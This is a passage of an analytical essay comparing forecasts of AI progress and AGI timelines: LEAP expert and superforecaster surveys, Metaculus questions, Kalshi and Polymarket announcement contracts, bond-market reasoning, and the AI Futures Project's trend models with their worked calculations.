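The complaint was that panelists had only three options and even the slow one included a great deal of progress, so people who expected less had no option that matched their view. Calling such a scenario "slow" could also shift people's sense of what normal progress looks like. As evidence, Bouchard pointed to Metaculus, where the median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, later than robots arrive in the slow scenario.

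The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Metaculus robot has to meet conditions that the slow scenario's robots don't. Panelists were also choosing the best overall match, so a world with clumsier robots could still count as slow. But Bouchard is right that the options affect how to read the numbers. The 28% covers every future closer to the slow scenario than to the other two, including futures with hardly any progress. The 23% likewise covers futures that fall some way short of Pulitzer-winning novels and new cancer cures. We don't know whether the labels pushed panelists towards faster forecasts. To find out, the institute would have to give some panelists differently worded scenarios, which is how AI Impacts discovered wording effects in its surveys.

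The other problem is that the share of votes a panelist expects an outcome to receive can differ from the probability she assigns to it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by titotal on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example, rounded here. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 85% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The share of votes she should expect is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Because the institute's scoring rule penalises squared error, 35% is her best answer, well above the 23% probability she assigns to rapid progress.

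If panelists answered the question exactly as written, and expected one in ten of their colleagues to vote the wrong way whatever happened, an average answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress about a 16% chance (calculated by treating the choice as rapid or not rapid). If they instead expected colleagues to be reluctant to call even rapid progress rapid, the chance they gave it would be higher than 23%.

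Many panelists probably didn't answer the question as written. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what the organisers were asking. One panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said that he had misread it. For anyone who gave their own probability of rapid progress by mistake, an answer of 23% would have meant a 23% chance. As titotal points out, nobody can now tell which question people thought they were answering. The figure still suggests, though only roughly, that experts considered rapid progress by 2030 possible but not the most likely outcome.

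The institute corrected its report and, on 25 November 2025, its launch post to explain that 23% is the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The organisers defended the question itself because the institute can count the votes in 2030, score the forecasts and reward accuracy, even though people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, gave the example of a panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob about his peers gets at least some information from him beyond his own opinion.

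The question doesn't clearly separate forecasters' views on AI progress from their predictions of the panel's vote. Someone might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel is sure to recognise it, or because they expect the panel to vote more or less at random. Titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, which nobody can score, and adding questions about the vote, which the institute can score. That seems clearly better, though it would make the survey longer.

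Karger also objected that the mistake made little difference to the report's main findings, and titotal largely agreed, since it affected one question out of 18. The institute had used the 23% to argue that its experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Wave 8 has since provided better evidence for that claim, because panelists gave the probability of a majority vote rather than a share of the votes. This removes the confusion between shares and probabilities, though panelists' doubts about their colleagues still affect the answer. How well a 23% answer for 2030 fits with a median date of 2050 is a question about coherence.

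### Do superforecasters expect less than experts?

After the first three waves, superforecasters seemed to expect slightly less AI progress than experts did. *Introducing LEAP* compares forecasts on questions where one answer clearly meant more progress than another. Superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 69% of the time, pointed to less progress 26% of the time, and pointed to more progress 4% of the time. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%.

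Later waves have made the picture less tidy. The figures below are medians, apart from the impact levels, which are averages.

| Question | Wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 1–3 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040 | 1–3 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year in which AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 5 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
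| AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 8 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 9 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The superforecasters were the most cautious group about self-driving cars, with forecasts below even the public's. In the early waves, new drugs were the only topic on which they expected far more from AI than the experts did. Since then, they have given earlier dates than the experts for AGI, a software milestone and ForecastBench, a test of AI systems' forecasting accuracy.

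Superforecasters have become more bullish to some extent since 2025, but that doesn't fully explain their answers in Wave 8. They gave an earlier date for AGI than the experts did (2047 versus 2050), but a lower figure for AI's impact on society. Perhaps they expect capable systems to arrive sooner but take longer to change society. However, the gap between the AGI dates is too small to conclude much from, and the two groups are close on most questions.

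The public usually expects less AI progress than experts or superforecasters do, and sometimes much less. But the groups that expect more progress also gave a higher chance of a major harm event by 2050, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The public put that chance at 35%, about half of what the other groups gave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

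The experts' professions seem to matter little. In the first three waves, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical of AI than people who build it. But each group had only 60 to 120 people, so the comparisons could easily miss a modest difference. The industry group also mixes a few employees of leading labs with many people from other firms, so the results can't show whether employees of the leading labs forecast earlier dates.

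An accurately reported forecast can still be described in a misleading way. In its summary of Wave 5, in February 2026, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on AI forecasting because of their 2028 date for ForecastBench. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that many of those who gave early dates didn't think the achievement would mean much. They pointed out in their rationales that the human score to beat came from a single exercise in 2024, and that AI systems now answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. And since the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, one of them might eventually beat the human score by luck.

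Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in people doubting that AI will soon overtake superforecasters. But the complaint has some merit. The institute's blog post mentioned that the significance of the achievement was debated, but only the full report explained the doubts. The superforecasters weren't unanimous either, as one thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". Readers can't take 2028 as the panel's answer to when AI will forecast better than the best people.

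### Uncertain experts or experts who disagree?

On many questions, LEAP's organisers ask each person for a low, a middle and a high forecast. The results can therefore show how much of the spread in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much comes from disagreement between experts. The averaged curves in the AI Impacts survey don't separate the two.

The researchers fit a distribution to each expert's three answers and combine the distributions into one. The variance of the combined distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose one expert's distribution has a mean of 30% and another's has a mean of 50%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average individual variance is 10² = 100. Each mean is 10 points from their average of 40%, so the variance of the means is also 100. The total variance is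 200, half from the experts' individual uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

Across all the questions in LEAP's first three waves that allowed the calculation, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between individuals. So even a forecast from an expert who is honest about being unsure understates the range of opinion among experts as a whole. If the two parts are equal, the standard deviation of the combined forecasts is about 1.4 times that of a typical individual's forecast (calculated).

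The median expert forecast, for example, that people would use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. The middle half of the experts' combined distribution runs from about 7% to 35%. Each expert's own uncertainty made up 65% of the variation for 2025 but 53% for 2030, so disagreement between experts accounts for a larger share of the variation in the later forecast.

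The exact split depends on the curves that the organisers fit, especially at the extremes. It is also an average over questions on topics from electricity use to mathematics, so it may not hold for AGI. But it suggests that a good part of the spread in AI forecasts would remain even if every forecaster fully stated their own uncertainty.

### What changed after the first wave

In Wave 8 the institute repeated a question from Wave 1 about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

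Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by about half, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 (calculated). The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The outcome that superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in the summer of 2025 to "technology of the century" nine months later.

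These changes are modest. Of the participants the institute compared, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. If the averages had shifted because of a general move towards more dramatic forecasts, we would expect far fewer people to have moved down. The same people answered both times, so a change in who replied can't explain the shift, though people who stay on a panel for nine months may differ from those who leave.

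Despite its title, the institute's Wave 8 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, describes a change in forecasts of AI's impact, not the date of AGI. It gives no previous LEAP forecast of that date to compare with 2050. Forecasters who now expect AI to have a greater impact by 2040 may also expect AGI sooner, or they may think AI will matter more without reaching AGI.

Two further waves, Wave 9 in May and June 2026 and Wave 10 in June and July, asked what would follow if progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. They did not produce a newer date or new figures for the three scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The median expert also expects economic growth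 in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. That is a large change, but much smaller than the description of the rapid scenario might suggest.

In Wave 9, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Calculating an overall figure would require the probability of each scenario. The 23% from Wave 1 can't be used for this because it is a forecast of votes.

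## What do prediction markets and forecasting platforms say?

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was 8 November 2030. That spring, LEAP's experts had put AGI at 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. In June, traders on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, put the chance that some company will claim before 2030 to have achieved AGI at 71%. These forecasts are about different events. Metaculus users predict when one AI system will pass a list of tests, LEAP panelists predict a vote of their own panel, and Kalshi traders predict a company's announcement.

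### How a price becomes a probability

Metaculus combines users' stated probabilities, or whole distributions when the question is about a date, into one forecast, with no betting. Manifold runs markets with play money, so users lose little when they forecast badly. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people use real money to buy and sell yes-or-no contracts on an event, and prices move as traders reassess the odds (The Korea Times, *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*, 2026).

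A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose it costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 70% chance. She expects to get back 70 cents on average, so she buys, and purchases like hers push the price up. Buying stops when no one with money left to bet expects a worthwhile profit. The price in cents is then a rough average of the traders' probabilities in percent, with more weight on people who bet more.

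A prediction market contract usually has more than one price. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* includes a contract on whether the AI company Anthropic will be worth $1.50–1.75 trillion when its shares start trading. On 4 November 2026, Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%, but a trader who put the chance anywhere between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade.

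### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), had about 1,800 forecasters by October 2026, and the harder one had about 1,900. In July, the median was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, both later than the medians in October 2026.

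| Metaculus question, 26 October 2026 | 25% date | Median date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI system | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| First general AI system | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

Metaculus originally presented the easier question as one about AGI itself. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four things that the system must be able to do:

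- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with people and machines and try to tell them apart, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
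- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from what is on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four, so developers can't combine four specialist programs. For instance, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that by February 2026 only the Atari game was left. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different models, so together they don't meet the "unified" condition. But a newer model can presumably do what its predecessors did, so the tally is reasonable but not conclusive evidence about which ability is missing. One trader in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because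 of both the Atari game and the "unified" condition.

Other people expected the Turing test to come last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can probe for a machine's weaknesses, whereas exam questions don't change in response to its answers. Whether GPT-4.5 met the standard therefore depends a good deal on how hard its judges tried.

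Metaculus settles the question on a direct demonstration, or on a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. An AI company gains little from showing that its best model can play an old video game, so part of the wait until September 2027 may be for someone to run the tests.

The 25% date falls a month before the forecast itself. A past date can be correct because the official date will be the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if judges accept the claim much later. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system is already out, while others may not have updated an old forecast.

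### A conversation, a model car and two exams

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the harder question's own list as it stood in March 2026. The programming item below comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on Manifold.

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine.
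- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

Metaculus collects one date for the whole list, so we have to infer which item forecasters expect to come last. The exam questions and programming exercises are the least likely to be last, because they resemble the work that language models already do best. The model car seems the most likely, because a robot has to handle many small parts and progress in chatbots doesn't guarantee progress in robotics. The two-hour conversation could also take a while, since a developer would have to prepare a model to pass as human under hostile questioning. Metaculus accepts a single successful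 demonstration of either, so the list is easier to satisfy than it looks.

Metaculus's strong AGI question is too weak to show that an AI can do most people's work. An AI could pass all four of its tests and still be unable to replace an accountant for a month, while LEAP's definition requires it to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on yes in April 2026. That figure is weak evidence, because only about seven people seem to have taken part and the market's creator will decide the answer by whether he feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

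Manifold's copy of the harder question had an "expected" date of 2036 on 18 April 2026, while the Metaculus median a month earlier was September 2032. Much of that gap could arise because an expected date is a mean rather than a median. If a trader thought AGI equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2038 or 2052, her median would be 2032 and her mean 2036. The Manifold market apparently had only 23 traders, so chance could explain the rest. The Information wrote, apparently in late 2025, that Manifold traders thought AGI equally likely to come before or after 2036. If the article meant this market, it treated a mean as a median.

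Metaculus users also forecast how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and their median in October 2026 was 28 months. Added to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. This odd order may mean very little, because only 357 people answered the superintelligence question and adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total.

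### Contracts that pay on an announcement

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out when a company claims to have achieved AGI. Kalshi's broadest contract, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, which the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare also offers, pays if any company officially announces before the deadline that it has achieved AGI. The company has to say so outright, so "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. At least two news outlets from a fixed list must have covered the company's finances or business, which rules out a firm registered just to trigger a payout. The announcement doesn't have to be true, and each company can define AGI as it likes.

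A narrower Kalshi contract, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays only if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. Polymarket's equivalent for this year is *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, listed on ClearMarket, a site that tracks such contracts.

| Contract | Date of prices | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, announcement by any company | 8 June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
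| Kalshi, announcement by OpenAI | 3 April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket, announcement by OpenAI | 3 June 2026 | 12% before 2027 |

Kalshi and Polymarket agree about OpenAI in 2026. Kalshi's price was 15% in April, and Polymarket's was about 12% on 3 June. If the announcement was equally likely on each remaining day of the year, Kalshi's 15% should have fallen to about 12% by 3 June because less of the year was left (calculated).

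The two Kalshi contracts have almost the same title but quite different prices. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists the any-company contract for "before 2030" at 57% on 28 March, while the OpenAI contract stood at 44% six days later. Taken literally, the 13-point gap is the chance that another company makes the claim by then and OpenAI doesn't.

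The Metaculus question depends on demonstrated ability and the Kalshi contracts on a company's announcement, so one could resolve without the other. A company might build a system that passes every test on the Metaculus list but not call it AGI, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators. The Metaculus question would then resolve, but the Kalshi contracts wouldn't pay. Or a struggling firm might announce AGI to impress investors, and the any-company contract would pay although nothing had changed technically. In September 2026 a Benzinga headline, *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), attributed that view to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A general remark like this wouldn't settle either Kalshi contract, because the company has to claim AGI as its own achievement.

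The June prices for the any-company contract also imply an odd drop in probability from 2029 to 2030. If nobody has announced AGI by the start of 2029, the implied chance that someone will during that year is 19%. If nobody does, the chance for 2030 is only 7% (both calculated from the prices). Perhaps traders think that any company willing to make the claim will make it soon, or perhaps they hadn't paid much attention to the later dates.

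### What distorts the prices

Few people bet on AGI. By 3 June 2026, traders had exchanged about $78,000 on Polymarket's OpenAI contract. The earlier version for 2025 attracted $358,000 from about 1,000 traders, according to the trade listing on Struct. By comparison, The Korea Times reports $6 million of trading on when Anthropic would go public.

Thin trading leaves pricing errors uncorrected. On 28 March, PredictMarketCap showed Kalshi prices that implied a 51% chance of an announcement before April 2028 but only a 48% chance of one before July 2028. The later deadline can't have the lower probability. If those prices were really available, a trader could have bought No on April for 49 cents and Yes on July for 48. At least one would pay $1, guaranteeing a profit of at least 3 cents on 97. But the trader might have had to wait until July 2028 to collect it, which would make the guaranteed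 return about 1.3% a year. A savings account could easily pay more, so correcting the error wasn't worth the trouble.

Locking up money also lowers the price a sensible trader will pay. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a trader can buy a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2030 if AGI has arrived by then. She thinks the chance is 50%, so her expected payout in four years is 50 cents. If she can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth 0.50 / 1.04⁴ = 43 cents to her now. Anyone who reads her top price as a probability will underestimate her forecast by seven percentage points.

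The same discount applies to No. A trader who believes the probability is 50% would pay at most 43 cents for No, which amounts to selling Yes at 57 cents. If all traders believed 50%, any price for Yes from 43 to 57 cents could last. The error can be larger for unlikely events. Even if AGI by 2030 were certain not to happen, No would be worth only 1 / 1.04⁴ = 85 cents today, so Yes could stay at 15 cents because no one would profit from pushing it down. Market prices can therefore overstate small probabilities for distant dates and be off in either direction for middling ones. An exchange that paid interest on traders' stakes would reduce the problem.

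Some traders may also doubt that their winnings will be worth anything, because AGI could cause a catastrophe or make everyone so rich that a few hundred dollars hardly matters. If our trader expects either outcome in a fifth of the cases in which the contract pays, Yes is worth 0.8 × 43 = 34 cents to her. No keeps its full value, so this effect does push prices down. It should be weaker for announcement contracts, since a company can claim AGI when the world has barely changed.

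Fees discourage traders from correcting small pricing errors. With a 2-cent fee, a trader who believes the probability is 72% won't buy at 71 cents. Fees don't explain every uncorrected price, since Struct lists none for Polymarket's 2025 contract. Kalshi also bars people with important non-public information from trading on the any-company contract. The staff who know most about a coming announcement are supposed to stay out, which is fairer to other traders but makes the price less informative.

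Forecasters on these platforms are also partly predicting how a question will be judged. If people disagree about whether a system meets the criteria for weakly general AI, the early Metaculus version lets the question's author and two AI experts he picks decide. Polymarket's 2025 contract relied mainly on OpenAI's own statements but also allowed for a consensus of credible reporting, and ClearMarket notes that the current one has several sources and no rule for when they conflict. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required "industry experts" to agree that it had arrived, and one user wouldn't bet because he thought such experts were biased. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also criticizes markets and Metaculus for covering too few questions. Conditional questions are especially rare on markets, which have to refund every bet if the condition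 is never met.

Finally, forecasters on these sites are self-selected, and Sarma and colleagues point out that some have a financial stake in AI and might gain from moving a price that journalists will quote. Moving the price wouldn't be expensive at these trading volumes. But they also note that the combined Metaculus forecast has been well calibrated on questions that have resolved, and that markets react to news faster than annual surveys. For AGI, that calibration makes Metaculus the more useful of these sources. It also has many more forecasters than Manifold's copy of the question, its criteria concern what a system can do, and its forecasters don't bet money, so locked-up funds can't distort the forecast.

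### Interest rates as a forecast

Three economists, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, look for investors' expectations in the bond market, which is far larger than prediction markets. They argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and those who expect it to kill them also have little reason to save. Savers would therefore demand a higher return before lending their money for decades.

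In a standard formula, the real interest rate is r = ρ + γg, where ρ is how much people discount the future, including for any yearly risk that they won't live to spend their savings, g is how fast they expect their spending to grow, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. A low real rate on thirty-year bonds would therefore suggest that investors as a whole don't expect explosive growth or extinction within thirty years.

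Inferring expectations about AI from bond prices avoids the problems of thin trading and disputed criteria. The main objection is that bond prices reflect what investors believe, and most investors may never have thought seriously about AGI. A better-informed investor could bet on rising rates, but she might wait years to be proved right and would have too little money to move the bond market alone. Expectations of AI could also lower rates, since workers who expect to lose their jobs to it might save more. And rates could rise because governments borrow more or companies borrow to build data centres, so a rise by itself would be weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI.

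## What do trend modellers and AI company staff say?

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the median date for an automated coder at mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at mid-2030. Both forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their research group is best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.

An AI company has an automated coder once, if forced to choose, it would lay off all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this milestone and still keep its engineers, because people and AI together may get more done than AI alone. The milestone also covers only coding, so an automated coder might be poor at choosing which experiments to run, and it wouldn't have to match an accountant or a lawyer. A forecast of 2028 for an automated coder therefore doesn't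 by itself contradict the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 for AGI.

### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on coding tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the horizon at an 80% success rate. The simplest forecast of the wait for an automated coder is d × log₂(H/h), where h is the present horizon, H is the horizon an automated coder would need, and d is the time the horizon takes to double.

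The dates below are based on a working year of 2,000 hours and, to keep the arithmetic simple, an assumed horizon of one hour for the best AI system in April 2026. A one-year horizon is then about 11 doublings away, and a three-year horizon about 12.6.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
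| Three years | January 2032 | June 2030 | September 2028 |
| One year | April 2031 | December 2029 | July 2028 |

Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one in April because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, the cut brings the date forward by 4 × log₂3, or about six months, whatever today's horizon is. The doubling time matters more, since shortening it from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by 19 months if the required horizon is three years.

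In the last column, the cut brings the date forward by only two months. The doublings speed up so quickly that infinitely many would take only 40 months. The horizon would therefore become infinite in August 2029, and any requirement, however long, would be met by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer this general kind of curve, called superexponential, because they think AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. That's a reasonable argument that the horizon will rise steeply some day, but it doesn't show whether the doublings are already getting quicker.

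The forecast dates depend heavily on this choice. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that a steady exponential would move his forecast for an automated coder to 2034, five years later than his own curve did. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows a larger effect, since changing the one parameter that controls the curve's shape could move its date from 2028 to 2049.

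The required horizon is also largely a guess. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he didn't know whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, those two requirements would be met almost three and a half years apart (calculated).

### When AI speeds up AI research

The full model tracks "effective compute" instead of calendar time. This is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a company can raise it by buying more chips or finding better training methods. The modellers estimate how much effective compute corresponds to the required horizon, then simulate how long companies will take to reach that amount. They expect computing power to grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment.

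In the model, AI contributes to its own development through software. Better AI does more of the coding, which lets researchers test more ideas, and the ideas that work make the next AI better. Two things weaken this loop. Experiments need computing power as well as code, so coding ten times faster doesn't let researchers run ten times as many experiments. And as researchers use up the easier improvements, each further one takes more work.

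METR (2026) gives a formula in which a gain in coding produces a smaller gain in research. If AI multiplies the amount of code researchers produce by M, and they used to spend a share β of their time coding, their research output is multiplied by M^β. With eight times as much code and a coding share of one half, research output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding, but also that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, research output is multiplied by only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8 (calculated).

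Changes in how the modellers treat this loop have moved their dates more than new data has. Their December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. With Lifland's median settings, the shift was five years, about two of which came from AI speeding up research less before the milestone. The older model effectively assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the speed of software progress forever, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. It also had a bug that made AI's contribution before the milestone too large.

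METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and doesn't use time horizons. It forecasts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This is a later milestone than automated coding because it includes deciding what to research, so the two models' forecasts may differ less than their dates suggest.

Other trend models estimate how much computing power AGI will need by comparison with the human brain. One by the researcher Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that newer data move its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 2034. A much cruder method projects AI companies' revenue forward until it rivals the world economy. Starting from about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end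 of 2031. Revenue trends seldom last that long, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

Forecasters then adjust their model's answer using their own judgement. In December, the model gave a median of late 2030 with Lifland's settings. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 10% date was mid-2027 and his 90% date was 2085.

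### What changed in April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project, although his December figure had been mid-2032. Both had switched to METR's revised measurements and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also pointed to the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, whose annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

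The AI Futures Project published its next update on 16 August 2026, adding a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead. The group described its dates as slightly earlier but not much changed, and by late November it had listed no newer timelines update. The August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, for example because no government intervenes to slow it down. The group admitted that it hadn't made this clear before, since its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none.

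Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model's estimates were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays the milestone beyond January 2030 would lower the 60% to 45% (0.75 × 60%).

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also changed what they extrapolate, and now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they assume uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028 (calculated from mid-August 2026).

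The advantage is that people disagree less about how much uplift an automated coder would give than about how long its time horizon would be, but nobody knows today's uplift very well. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks its study understated the gain because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, their average estimate was 4. If Kokotajlo's other two estimates stay the same, the forecast is May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4 (both calculated).

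The estimated growth rate also relies heavily on reports from Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the gain above 1 doubled every two months. But the earlier figure was a median from heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one was a geometric mean. The model behind the later figure was also unusually strong for its date. The AI Futures Project allows for this by lengthening the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly to give weight to colleagues who think growth is slower.

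The group acknowledges that staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that this wouldn't affect the estimated growth rate unless the exaggeration was getting worse. That is roughly right if staff always inflate the gain by the same proportion, but the estimate of today's gain would still be too high, which would make the forecast date too early.

A reader of the August update objected that AI that speeds up human coders can't necessarily work without them. If the AI can't do one essential part of the job, it produces nothing on its own, however much it helps a team that includes humans. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift is a fair sign of how close it is to doing everything. This seems plausible while the tasks left to humans are ordinary, but it would fail if a small part of the work, such as noticing that an AI has misunderstood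 the purpose of a project, stayed difficult for AI for years.

The August model also extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. With the old time-horizon method, there are now three ways to date the automated coder, and all three give similar answers. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is fairly weak evidence because the same people chose the settings for all three methods and fed them into the same larger model. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, although Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model. They concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

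A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project update quoted the dates in Kokotajlo's charts. Uplift alone gave a median of October 2027 for the automated coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. That median is earlier than the simple calculation's May 2028, partly because uplift grows faster in the full model as AI takes over more tasks. Kokotajlo's overall median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was November 2028. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a 2026 interview with him, give his median for the full automation of AI research and development as the end of 2028.

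### Forecasts and targets from company leaders

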